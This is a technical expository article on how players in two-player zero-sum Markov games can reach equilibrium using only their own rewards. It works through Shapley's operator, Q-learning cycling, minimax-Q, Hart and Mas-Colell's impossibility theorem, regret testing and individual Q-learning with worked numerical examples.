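# Learning zero-sum Markov games from one's own rewards alone

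## What does each player see, and what counts as having learned?

A zero-sum Markov game models two opponents who play repeatedly in changing circumstances. The game is always in one of a finite number of states. The players choose their actions at the same time, and the state and the two actions together determine how much one player wins from the other and how likely each state is to come next. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and many authors still call it a stochastic game. Two better-known models are special cases. A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state, so the players face the same table of payoffs in every round. A Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards how to act), is a Markov game in which only one player has any choices to make.

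Shapley showed how to compute good play for someone who knows the whole game. Suppose instead that each player sees only the current state, its own actions and its own rewards. It doesn't know the payoff table or the transition probabilities, and it can't see what the opponent did. To each player, the opponent then appears to be part of the environment, which keeps changing because the opponent is learning too. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first simple rules that a self-interested player might plausibly follow and that provably lets both players reach an equilibrium in this setting. The paper's motivating cases are multi-robot control, urban traffic and economic life, where agents decide without a coordinator.

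### The game and its vocabulary

In state s, player 1 picks action a and player 2 picks action b. Player 1 receives the reward r(s, a, b) and player 2 receives −r(s, a, b), which makes the game zero-sum. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b). Play never ends, so a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, keeps the total reward finite. A reward that arrives k rounds from now is multiplied by γᵏ.

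A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. (Such a policy ignores the date and the history of play. Players could do more complicated things, but in these games an equilibrium in such simple policies always exists.) Once both players have fixed their policies, the value v(s) is the discounted reward that player 1 can expect from state s onwards; player 2's value is −v(s). The global Q-function is the expected discounted reward for a state and a pair of actions, one from each player:

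Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′), summing over next states s′.

The local q-function is the average of Q over the opponent's policy y, so that it depends only on the state and one's own action:

q(s, a) = Σ y(b | s) Q(s, a, b), summing over the opponent's actions b.

What a player sees determines what it can estimate. A player who never sees the opponent's action b cannot fill in a table that has a column for each b. It can fill in a table for q, which averages over the opponent's actions. If the player takes action a in state s many times and averages what follows, the result approaches q(s, a), provided that the opponent's policy stays fixed.

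A small game illustrates these quantities. It has two states, A and B, two actions for each player, and a discount factor of 1/2. All that matters is whether the two actions match.

| State and actions | Reward to player 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A, match | +1 | A with chance 3/4, B with chance 1/4 |
| A, mismatch | −1 | A with chance 1/4, B with chance 3/4 |
| B, match | 2 | A or B with equal chance |
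| B, mismatch | 0 | A or B with equal chance |

Player 1 wants matches and player 2 wants mismatches. A match in state A rewards player 1 immediately but has the slight drawback of making the game more likely to stay in A, the less rewarding of the two states.

### Shapley's operator and the value of the game

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. To find one, suppose that somebody has supplied a guess v for what the game is worth from the next round on. The current round is then an ordinary matrix game whose entries are the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next state. Every zero-sum matrix game has a single value, written val: the most that player 1 can guarantee itself, which is also the least to which player 2 can hold it. Shapley's operator T replaces the guess at each state with the value of that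 matrix game:

(Tv)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where the bracket stands for a matrix with a row for each a and a column for each b.

T is a contraction: it brings any two guesses closer together. Take guesses v and w that differ by at most d at any state. At each state they produce matrices with the same immediate rewards, so the entries differ only by γ times an average of v − w, which is at most γd. Taking the value of each matrix cannot magnify that difference, because if no entry changes by more than c, player 1 can still guarantee what it could before, to within c. So Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. There cannot be two different fixed points, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Applying T repeatedly, a procedure called value iteration, therefore leads from any starting guess to the same fixed point. Ozdaglar, Sayin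 and Zhang (2021) present the argument in this form in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, and add that it has no counterpart when the players' interests are not opposed, since such games have no unique value to iterate on.

Instead of a discount, Shapley's own games had some positive probability of ending after each round. If σ is the smallest of those probabilities, T contracts by the factor 1 − σ. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) works through the proof, including the step that connects the fixed point to the infinite game. If payoffs are no larger than M, the rounds after t can change the total by at most (1 − σ)ᵗM/σ, which vanishes as t grows. A discount factor of 1/2 is equivalent to tossing a fair coin after each round to decide whether to continue. In the two-state game, where the largest payoff is 2, the bound starts at 4 and halves with each round.

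The fixed point is easy to work out there. In A, a match is worth 1 + ½(¾v(A) + ¼v(B)) and a mismatch −1 + ½(¼v(A) + ¾v(B)). When a match is worth more than a mismatch, the only equilibrium of such a two-by-two table is for both players to mix evenly, and the value is the plain average of the two entries. That gives

v(A) = (v(A) + v(B))/4 and v(B) = 1 + (v(A) + v(B))/4.

So v(B) = v(A) + 1, and the solution is v(A) = 0.5 and v(B) = 1.5, with even mixing in both states. Value iteration from (0, 0) gives (0, 1), then (0.25, 1.25), then (0.375, 1.375). These are the values of the game cut off after one, two and three rounds. After the first iteration, the error in each state halves at every step, as a discount factor of 1/2 requires.

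At this equilibrium, the global Q-function in A is 1.375 for a match and −0.375 for a mismatch. The local q-function is 0.5 for both of player 1's actions, so a learner that reaches this target has no reason, based on its own estimates, to prefer either action. Away from equilibrium, its estimates do give it a reason. If player 1 keeps mixing evenly but player 2 chooses action 1 in state A three times in four, player 1's local q-function in A becomes 0.9375 for action 1 and 0.0625 for action 2. The values stay at 0.5 and 1.5, because player 1's even mixing makes a match equally likely as a mismatch whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can therefore detect player 2's preference for action 1 from its own rewards, without seeing any of player 2's actions.

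The Nash gap measures how bad that pair of policies is. It is the sum of what each player could gain by changing policy alone, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Because the rewards sum to zero, the gap equals the most player 1 could get against player 2's policy, minus the least player 1's current policy could get against any policy of player 2. Here player 2 has nothing to gain. Player 1 could always play action 1 in A, which would raise its value from 0.5 to 1.2 in A and from 1.5 to about 1.73 in B. The gap is therefore 0.7 for a game that starts in A and about 0.23 for one that starts in B.

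Papers differ over the details of this measure, which matters when comparing their rates. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sums the gains over the players and averages over a distribution of starting states. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) also sums over the players, but takes the worst starting state (0.7 in the example) and calls the result the duality gap. Sayin and colleagues require that neither player gain more than some ε, which amounts to measuring the larger of the two gains. The treatment of starting states can matter a good deal, since in the example the gap from A is three times the gap from B. For a given starting state, using the larger gain instead of the sum changes the figure by a factor of two at most. Here, "Nash gap"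 means the sum of the two gains.

### Four grades of information

Shapley's procedure requires the most information a player could have, which is the full model of every reward and every transition probability. A player with the model can find an equilibrium policy without playing.

One grade down, the player sees the probabilities in the opponent's policy as play goes on. In a matrix game, a player who knows its own payoffs can then work out its exact expected payoff for every action, including those it did not take. In a closely related setting, the player does not see the policy but is given the resulting expected payoffs. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) calls it full feedback when each player receives its exact local q-function after every episode, and partial feedback when each player gets only its own trajectory of states,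 actions and costs.

In a setting with less information, the player sees only which actions the opponent took. Fictitious play, a rule from 1951, uses this information. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as a fixed policy, and plays a best response to it. The opponent's policy isn't actually fixed, because the opponent is adapting too, but in zero-sum matrix games the frequencies still converge to an equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues extend the rule to Markov games, with a separate count for each state. One version is for players who know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities, and the other is for players who don't. The second version is possible because a player who sees both actions can learn the global Q-function from experience.

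In payoff-based learning, the least informed setting, a player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Much of the literature calls this learning from bandit feedback, after the slot machines in which a gambler learns only about the arm just pulled. *The Harder Path* (2026), a study of matrix games, uses the term for players who do not know the payoff matrix and observe only their own losses or rewards. "Radically uncoupled" is a stricter term for payoff-based rules that also use no knowledge of the opponent's payoffs, or even of the opponent's existence. Sayin and colleagues' players do not know that the game is zero-sum. Yorulmaz and colleagues also explicitly forbid the players from sharing random bits, so they cannot coordinate by using the same coin flip.

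"Own rewards only" describes what a player observes during play, but the player may know quite a lot beforehand. Sayin and colleagues let each player know a bound on the size of the rewards. Zhang's rule sets its step sizes from the number of actions that both players have. Although this is modest information, a player who uses it must know that it has an opponent, so the rule is payoff-based but not radically uncoupled in the strict sense.

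The ranking is also only partial, because rewards and the opponent's actions are separate pieces of information and a player could see the second without the first. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) studies this case, in which the learner sees all of the opponent's actions but never the payoffs. Learning this way would be impossible in the two-state game, since a player couldn't tell from the actions alone whether it was the one who wanted matches. The paper therefore restricts itself to symmetric games. In the basic form of symmetry, exchanging the two players' actions in any state reverses the sign of the payoff. Such a game has a value of zero, so the learner aims to force a draw.

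It does so by a form of copying. The learner keeps an invented payoff table, all zeros at first, and plays the safest policy for that table. Whenever the two players' actions differ, it lowers the payoff for the pair just played and raises the payoff for the same pair with the roles exchanged, which pulls its own play towards what the opponent chose. Even if the opponent knows the entire game, the learner's total payoff over T episodes of H rounds stays, in expectation, within the order of n√(T|S|H) of zero, where n is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Ablin and Cohen prove that no learner can improve on that order, and it implies that the average payoff per episode tends to zero. They also show that two seemingly broader notions of symmetry, which constrain the value of whole policies rather than single states, reduce to the state-by-state one. The result is strong for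 a learner that knows so little, but it depends heavily on the symmetry, which gives the learner information it would otherwise have to get from rewards. The two-state game lacks this symmetry, because swapping the actions in a match still gives a match, worth +1 to the same player.

### Rational and convergent

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposed two properties that a learner should have among other learners, and most later work has kept them. A learning rule is rational if it learns a best response whenever the opponent's policy converges. It is convergent if two players who both use it converge to an equilibrium. Zhang's formal version of rationality assumes that player 2's policies converge to a limit, and requires that the shortfall of player 1's current policy relative to a best response to that limit tend to zero at every state.

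Neither convergence nor rationality implies the other. Value iteration converges, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is not rational, because its output does not depend on how the opponent plays. If player 2 always plays action 1 in the two-state game, value iteration still recommends even mixing, which is worth 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B. A player who noticed the pattern would match action 1 every time and collect about 2.29 from A and 3.43 from B.

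The opposite failure appears with a player who always switches to a best response to the opponent's current policy. This is optimal against an opponent whose policy is fixed. But suppose two such players take turns in a matrix game with the rewards of state A, +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Player 2 switches after a match and player 1 switches after a mismatch, so they return to their starting policies after four switches.

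Bowling and Veloso examined the reinforcement learning algorithms of their day and found none that was both rational and convergent. They proposed a new one that learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved that it is rational, but their evidence that it converges came only from experiments on a number of games.

"Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and it guarantees nothing against an opponent whose strategy never settles. Convergence, too, must not depend on a hidden arrangement between the players. If one player has to learn much more slowly than the other, Sayin and colleagues count that as implicit coordination, because someone must have decided which player would be slower.

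What counts as having learned also depends on whether the average policies or the policies being played must converge. In the four-switch cycle, each player uses each action exactly half the time, so the average of their policies over a full cycle is the equilibrium. But the policies being played have a Nash gap of 2 in every round, the largest the game allows. A guarantee about averages is enough for someone who wants to compute an equilibrium and can take the average at the end, but it may be nearly useless to someone who cares how the players behave. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the policies being played approach equilibrium, and its rates are studied separately. Sayin and colleagues' theorem does not establish last-iterate convergence, because it is about the value estimates and a weighted average of past policies.

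### Learning from noisy samples

To apply Shapley's operator, a player needs averages over the next state and over the opponent's actions. A payoff-based learner gets one sample at a time. The theory that connects the two is stochastic approximation, which began when Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, asked how to find the level at which an experiment gives a desired average response when every trial is noisy. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2021), in *Recent Advances in Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Optimization and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem as solving f(θ) = 0 from noisy measurements of f. The basic update is

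θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + αₖ [ f(θₖ) + noise ],

where αₖ is the step size. When θ is a value estimate v̂ and both players' policies are fixed, the bracket becomes the difference between a fresh sample and the old estimate:

v̂(s) ← v̂(s) + αₖ [ r + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s) ].

In the two-state game with even mixing, suppose player 1's estimate for A is 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for B is 1, below the true value of 1.5. The game is in B, the actions match, and the next state is A. The sample is 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 2.25, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate for B from 1 to 1.125. A mismatch followed by A would have produced a sample of 0.25 and moved the estimate the wrong way, to 0.925. The samples average 1.375 over the four equally likely outcomes, so the updates move the estimate toward the true value on average, even though individual updates can move it away.

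The usual conditions for the drift to outweigh the noise are that the step sizes αₖ tend to zero, that their sum is infinite, and that the sum of their squares is finite. If the sum of the steps were finite, the estimate could stop short of the answer. The condition on the squares limits the total variance that the noise can contribute. Steps of k^(−ρ) satisfy all three conditions when ρ is above 1/2 and at most 1, and ρ = 1 gives the ordinary running average. With a constant step, the estimate keeps fluctuating indefinitely. Ozdaglar and colleagues do not need the condition on the squares in their fictitious play for players who know the model, because those players compute the average over next states instead of sampling it.

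A Markov game complicates this textbook picture in two ways. First, each step updates only the estimate for the state just visited, which Karandikar and Vidyasagar call asynchronous stochastic approximation. Sayin and colleagues and Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore let the step size depend on the number of visits to a state rather than the total number of steps. Second, and more seriously, the function f depends on the opponent's policy, so it changes from one step to the next when the opponent is also learning.

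## Why does ordinary Q-learning fail against another learner, and what repairs it in a repeated matrix game?

Q-learning is the standard way of learning from samples what each action is worth. The learner keeps an estimate for each of its own actions in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. For a single learner in a fixed environment there is a guarantee, which Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, credits to Watkins and Dayan: the estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and averages new samples in slowly enough. In a matrix game the future adds the same amount to every action, so the rule can leave it out. What remains is a running average of rewards:

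q(a) ← q(a) + α [ r − q(a) ].

### Two Q-learners in matching pennies

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the actions match and loses 1 if they don't, as in state A of the earlier example. In the only equilibrium, both players play each action with probability 1/2. Suppose both players are greedy Q-learners, so each plays the action with the higher estimate. All estimates start at zero, the step size is 1/2, and both players break the opening tie by playing action 1.

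| Round | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 1's estimates afterwards | Player 2's estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0 | −0.50, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.25, 0 | −0.50, 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.25, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.25, 0.75 | −0.50, −0.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.25, −0.13 | 0.25, −0.63 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −0.25, −0.56 | 0.63, −0.63 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.38, −0.56 | −0.19, −0.63 |

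By round 7 the players are back at their starting pair of actions. They keep cycling through the same four pairs, more slowly each time, because a losing player has to lose more often before its current action looks worse than the one it abandoned. The successive pairs last 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 rounds.

Each player averages samples of an action's value, but that value changes as the opponent's strategy changes. If player 2 chooses action 1 with probability y, then player 1's expected payoff from action 1 is 2y − 1. When y falls from 3/4 to 1/4, this payoff falls from 0.5 to −0.5, although the rules of the game haven't changed. The average still includes older samples, drawn when player 2 played a different strategy. This is the non-stationarity problem, which Sayin and colleagues regard as the main difficulty of decentralized learning.

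A smaller step size doesn't help these two players, because a greedy learner always plays a single action, which keeps the Nash gap at 2. Q-learning fails here both because its target moves and because the greedy rule couldn't play the equilibrium even if the equilibrium were known.

Littman's experiments illustrate the second fault. He trained each policy for a million steps on a toy version of soccer, played on a four-by-five grid. One Q-learner trained against a random player and another against a second Q-learner, and both then won over 99% of their games against a random player. Littman next froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. Neither policy scored a goal against its challenger, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, which the challengers learned.

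A greedy player can be exploited even if it is never frozen and keeps adapting, because an opponent who knew its rule and starting estimates could predict every move and win every round. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman reports the criticism that a player who keeps adapting may not need a random policy, since it can change course as soon as somebody exploits it. The table gives this some support, because each greedy player wins six of the first twelve rounds, but they break even only because they are equally naive.

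### Minimax-Q and unequal speeds

Littman's own remedy was minimax-Q, which is in effect Shapley's value iteration run on samples. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) for every state s and pair of actions (a, b). After each step, the learner moves the entry for that state and action pair towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then treats the current state's table as a matrix game and computes the mixed policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. That payoff becomes the state's new value.

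The policies it learned in the soccer game were much harder to exploit, winning 35% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers. A perfect policy would have broken even, so a million steps was not quite enough to learn one. Littman couldn't yet prove that the method converges, but later did so with Csaba Szepesvári.

A player who sees only its own rewards can't use minimax-Q, though. The learner has to see the opponent's action b to know which entry to update. It also has to know that the game is zero-sum, because the guaranteed payoff is the right target only against an opponent who wants to minimise it. And at every step it has to find that payoff by solving a linear program, an optimization problem with one constraint for each of the opponent's actions. Littman called this "somewhat problematic" as the inner loop of a learning rule. Sayin and colleagues add that minimax-Q, like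 value iteration, isn't rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense.

Another family of remedies deals with the moving target by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. The slow player looks almost fixed to the fast one, so the fast player faces an ordinary learning problem and settles near a best response. The slow player then learns, in effect, against an opponent who always best-responds. Chen and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods of this kind, which adjust the policy directly in the direction of higher reward. One player takes larger steps, or one holds its policy fixed while the other catches up. A difference in speed need not change the equilibrium. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates in Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) plots gradient learners in matching pennies, where unequal rates stretch the paths along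 the faster player's axis but do not move the fixed points.

Sayin and colleagues object to the hidden coordination this requires. Leslie (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in games*, avoids it with random step sizes. Each player draws an exponent ρ at random between 1/2 and 1 and uses steps that shrink like n^(−ρ), where n counts the rounds. Two independent draws are almost certain to differ, so one player eventually learns far more slowly than the other without any agreement.

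This works in principle, and Leslie shows that unequal speeds lead to convergence in some games where players with equal speeds cycle. In practice it seems much weaker. If the two exponents differ by 0.1, the ratio of the step sizes after n rounds is n^0.1, so it takes ten billion rounds for one player to become ten times slower than the other.

### What Hart and Mas-Colell proved

Perhaps we should not expect a simple symmetric rule to exist. The best-known reason for pessimism is a theorem in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003). It concerns players who adjust their policies continuously, according to a differential equation. The equation is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current policies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. These players have more information than payoff-based learners usually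 do, since they can see each other's policies in full.

The theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. It requires the adjustment rule to be smooth and the equilibrium to be stable in the usual sense, meaning that the equation linearised there has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so small disturbances die out. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game of a family that contains one of their example games and all games with nearly the same payoffs.

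One of their examples has three players with two actions each, and its proof is short. Each player wants to mismatch the next player round the circle, and the reward for one kind of mismatch is a number close to 1 that can differ between players. When all three numbers are 1, each player plays both actions with equal probability at the equilibrium. Player 3's number determines player 1's equilibrium probabilities, because player 1's mixing must keep player 3 indifferent between its two actions.

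If player 3's number changes slightly, player 1's equilibrium probability becomes some y near 1/2 while the other two stay at 1/2. Nobody moves at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in this new game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled player 1 doesn't move at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game either. This holds for every y near 1/2, so player 1's speed doesn't respond to small changes in its own policy. The same is true of players 2 and 3. These three zero responses form the diagonal of the linearised equation's matrix. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal, which is zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and this contradicts stability.

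The crucial step changes one player's payoffs and leaves everybody else's alone. That is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, because player 2's payoffs are always the negatives of player 1's. A family made up only of zero-sum games therefore never contains all the nearby games that the theorem needs. Hart and Mas-Colell point this out and list zero-sum games among the special families for which convergent uncoupled rules exist. The players don't have to know that they are in such a family, because their own payoffs contain information about the opponent's either way.

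### Regret testing

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives such a rule, which uses only a player's own payoffs and works in every finite two-player game, zero-sum or not. Each player has a finite stock of mixed policies and uses one of them for a "day" of s rounds, except in occasional rounds, chosen at random, when it picks an action uniformly at random. At the end of the day, it compares its average payoff in the normal rounds with the average payoff each action earned in the random ones. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player replaces its policy with one drawn at random from the stock, where every policy must have some chance of being drawn. Otherwise it keeps its policy for another day.

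This is closer to random search with a quality check than to gradual learning. The players find a pair of policies close to equilibrium by chance, and they usually keep it for a long time because neither then has much regret. Foster and Young prove that, for any ε > 0 and suitable settings, the policies in play at any sufficiently late moment form an ε-equilibrium (neither player can gain more than ε) with probability at least 1 − ε. Any fixed choice of settings may fail for some games, but the result holds for all games if the players slowly tighten the settings. Germano and Lugosi modify the rule further and obtain convergence with probability 1.

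Even a randomized uncoupled rule cannot make behaviour converge with probability 1 to near-equilibrium in every finite two-player game if it depends only on a limited stretch of past play. Foster and Young report this second impossibility theorem from the work that became Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*. The theorem does not apply to regret testing, because a player's current policy was drawn at random at an earlier time, which may be arbitrarily far back.

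Foster and Young's rule is general, but the explicit settings they give as sufficient for their theorem are impractically large. For a game with two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, those settings require a stock of about 54,000 policies per player and a day of roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. Nobody claims that the settings are tight, but even after a very large improvement the rule would still be useful only as an existence proof. For zero-sum games, one would hope to do better by having each player improve its policy a little at a time.

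### Individual Q-learning

Fictitious play gives some grounds for that hope, since it succeeds in zero-sum matrix games even when the player is wrong about the opponent. The question is whether a player who never sees the opponent's actions can do something similar.

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, showed that it can, with two changes to Q-learning. In each round a player does the following:

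1. It turns its estimates into a policy by the softmax formula, π(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(a′)/τ), where the sum runs over all its actions a′. The temperature τ > 0 sets how random the policy is.
2. It draws an action a from π, plays it and receives a reward r.
3. It updates the estimate for that action only, with a step divided by the probability of having chosen it: q(a) ← q(a) + (α/π(a)) [ r − q(a) ].

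The softmax policy is a smoothed best response because it favours actions with higher estimated values but gives every action some chance. It changes gradually as the estimates change, whereas a greedy policy would jump. The division in step 3 follows a 1998 suggestion by Fudenberg and Levine. Leslie's reason for it is that a player who rarely tries an action must give each sample of it more weight.

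The division has an exact effect, which takes only a line to derive. Write r̄(a) for the average reward of action a against the opponent's current policy. The player chooses a with probability π(a), and only then does q(a) change. The expected change in q(a) is therefore

π(a) × (α/π(a)) × [ r̄(a) − q(a) ] = α [ r̄(a) − q(a) ].

Dividing the step size α by the chosen action's probability makes every estimate move, on average, the same fraction α of the way to its target each round, however often the player uses the action. Suppose the estimates are 1 and 0, the temperature is 1 and α is 0.1. The softmax probabilities are then 0.731 and 0.269, so the steps are 0.137 for the first action and 0.372 for the second. Multiplying each step by its probability gives 0.1, so both estimates move 10% of the way to their targets in an average round. Under the ordinary rule they would move 7.3% and 2.7%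 of the way, and the estimate for the less-used action would adjust more slowly.

Dividing the step size α by an action's probability makes the estimates noisier. An action with probability 0.01 gets a step of 100α, and if that is greater than 1, the estimate overshoots the sampled reward. Leslie assumes that the estimates stay bounded. Sayin and colleagues later ensured this by capping the step at 1.

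### Why the chase dies out

When the steps are small, the noise averages out and the estimates follow a differential equation. With r(a, b) for player 1's reward, as before, it reads

dq₁(a)/dt = Σ π₂(b) r(a, b) − q₁(a), summing over player 2's actions b,

dq₂(b)/dt = −Σ π₁(a) r(a, b) − q₂(b), summing over player 1's actions a,

where π₁ and π₂ are the softmax policies for q₁ and q₂. Each list of estimates heads straight for the payoffs that the opponent's current policy implies.

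Suppose that player 1's estimates equal the payoffs it would expect against some mixed policy z of player 2. If all the estimates move at the same rate, this remains true, and z drifts towards the policy that player 2 is actually using: dz/dt = π₂ − z. The learner behaves as though it held a belief about player 2 and kept updating it, as in smoothed fictitious play, although it has never seen player 2's actions and may not know that player 2 exists. If the estimates moved at different rates, they would soon stop matching any single belief. Leslie proves that, with equal rates, even if the estimates initially match no mixed policy, the part that fits no belief decays exponentially.

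In matching pennies one can follow the whole motion by hand. Let u be player 1's estimate for action 1 minus its estimate for action 2, and let w be the same difference for player 2. With two actions, softmax reduces to the S-shaped function tanh, and the equations become

u′ = 2 tanh(w/2τ) − u,

w′ = −2 tanh(u/2τ) − w.

The tanh terms make the players chase each other as before, with player 1 leaning towards whatever player 2 favours and player 2 leaning away from whatever player 1 favours. The new effect comes from the terms −u and −w, which arise from averaging and pull both differences back to zero, where both players mix evenly.

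To see that the pull wins, consider the quantity log cosh(u/2τ) + log cosh(w/2τ), which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Its rate of change is

−[ u tanh(u/2τ) + w tanh(w/2τ) ] / 2τ,

which is negative except at the equilibrium. The two chase terms have cancelled exactly, because what one player gains by them the other loses. A quantity that falls along every path in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it shows that the estimates settle at the equilibrium from any starting point.

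Near the equilibrium, the path spirals inward, with its distance from the centre shrinking at rate 1 while it turns at rate 1/τ. In one full turn, the distance falls by a factor of over 500 at temperature 1, by a factor of about 1.9 at temperature 0.1, and by about 6% at temperature 0.01. A nearly greedy player therefore circles the equilibrium many times before it settles.

Leslie and Collins prove last-iterate convergence for zero-sum matrix games in general. The policies converge with probability 1 to a unique pair if the estimates stay bounded and the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions of stochastic approximation. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Its proof relies on the division, but it doesn't show that the division is necessary. Chen and colleagues, for example, keep the undivided step and smooth the changes in the policy instead.

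### The smoothing bias

The limit is a pair of policies in which each is the smoothed best response to the other. Leslie and Collins call this a Nash distribution. It is not quite a Nash equilibrium, although the two coincide in matching pennies because of that game's symmetry. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. Softmax gives actions with equal estimates equal probabilities, so a softmax player with correct estimates cannot play an equilibrium that requires an uneven mix.

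The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) is a simple case. Let x be the probability of player 1's first action and y that of player 2's. Player 1's actions are worth 2y and 1 − y, which are equal when y = 1/3, and the same calculation for player 2 gives x = 1/3. The value of the game is 2/3. At a softmax fixed point, on the other hand, x and y must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3y − 1)/τ)) and y = 1 / (1 + exp((3x − 1)/τ)).

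Solving the two equations numerically gives the following.

| Temperature | x | y | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.359 | 0.314 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.0046 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

At temperature τ = 1, player 1 uses its first action more than half the time, so player 2 could cut its average loss from 0.683 to 0.478 by always playing its second action. Player 1 could gain only about 0.04 by changing its own policy, so most of the gap comes from player 2. As the temperature falls, the gap shrinks almost in proportion, and it is close to 0.46τ when τ is small.

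When both players use softmax, the Nash gap is at most τ log(mn) in a game where one player has m actions and the other has n. Softmax maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy, a measure of randomness that lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of actions. Each player can therefore fall short of its best payoff by at most τ times that logarithm, and the Nash gap is the sum of the two shortfalls. For the matrix above, the bound is about 1.39τ, roughly three times the actual gap at low temperatures.

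A very low temperature makes the bias small, but it also leaves some actions rarely sampled. In this game player 1's payoffs run from 0 to 2, so its two estimates can differ by as much as 2 while staying within that range. At temperature 1, the probability of the action with the lower estimate never falls below about 0.12. At temperature 0.1, it can drop to about 2 in a billion, and a player that wrongly underestimates an action may then wait half a billion rounds, on average, before trying it again.

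## How are the update rules extended to games with many states?

The payoff table in a matrix game is fixed, so a softmax learner only has to adapt to changes in the opponent's policy. In a Markov game, the players in effect play a matrix game at each state, called the stage game, whose entries are given by the global Q-function. These entries also change during learning, because they depend on how both players will behave later, and both are still learning.

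In the two-state game, a player who expects later rounds to be worth 0 values a match in state A at +1 and a mismatch at −1. With the correct values of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, a match is worth 1.375 and a mismatch −0.375. So the stage game in A changes as the players learn B's value, even if neither changes its policy in A.

A player's policy depends on its local q-function, which depends on the opponent's policy and on the stage game. The stage game depends on the values of the states, which depend on both players' policies. Because of this circular dependence, the convergence results for matrix games, which assume a fixed payoff table, don't apply directly.

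One approach is to give each state its exact value under the players' current policies and update that value whenever a policy changes. Perkins studied such a process in 2013 but could show convergence only when the discount factor was low enough, according to *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020).

One could also turn the whole Markov game into a single large matrix game, in which each action is a complete deterministic policy. With ten states and two actions per state, each player then has 1,024 actions. Leslie and colleagues also point out that mixing over complete policies isn't the same as mixing at each visit. Their example has one player and two states. In state α, action a gives a reward of 0 and the game stays there. Action b gives a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the game to state β, where the player receives −4 in every round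 forever. With a discount factor of 1/2, always playing a is worth 0 and always playing b is worth −4/3. A player who tosses a fair coin once and sticks to the result expects −2/3, while a player who tosses it again at every visit to α expects −0.8. A matrix-game rule would learn the probabilities for the single toss, but a policy in a Markov game randomizes anew at every visit.

### Letting the values lag behind

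Leslie and colleagues break the circle at the values. They keep a guess u(s), called the continuation payoff, of what each state is worth to player 1, and the guesses define a stage game at every state. Let x(s) and y(s) be the two players' current policies in state s, and f(s) the payoff these policies give player 1 in the stage game there. Time runs continuously, and the guesses and policies change together:

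du(s)/dt = [ f(s) − u(s) ] / t,

dx(s)/dt = (best response to y(s)) − x(s), and likewise for y(s).

Each policy moves at a constant rate towards the best response in the current stage game. The guess u(s) is essentially the average of the stage-game payoffs so far, so it moves more and more slowly, at a speed of order 1/t.

If the stage game were fixed, the policies' Nash gap would shrink like e^(−t). Eventually the stage game changes so slowly by comparison that the policies can stay close to its equilibrium. The payoff f(s) is then close to the value of the stage game, and u(s) drifts towards the number that Shapley's operator would give for state s, without either player computing the value of a matrix game.

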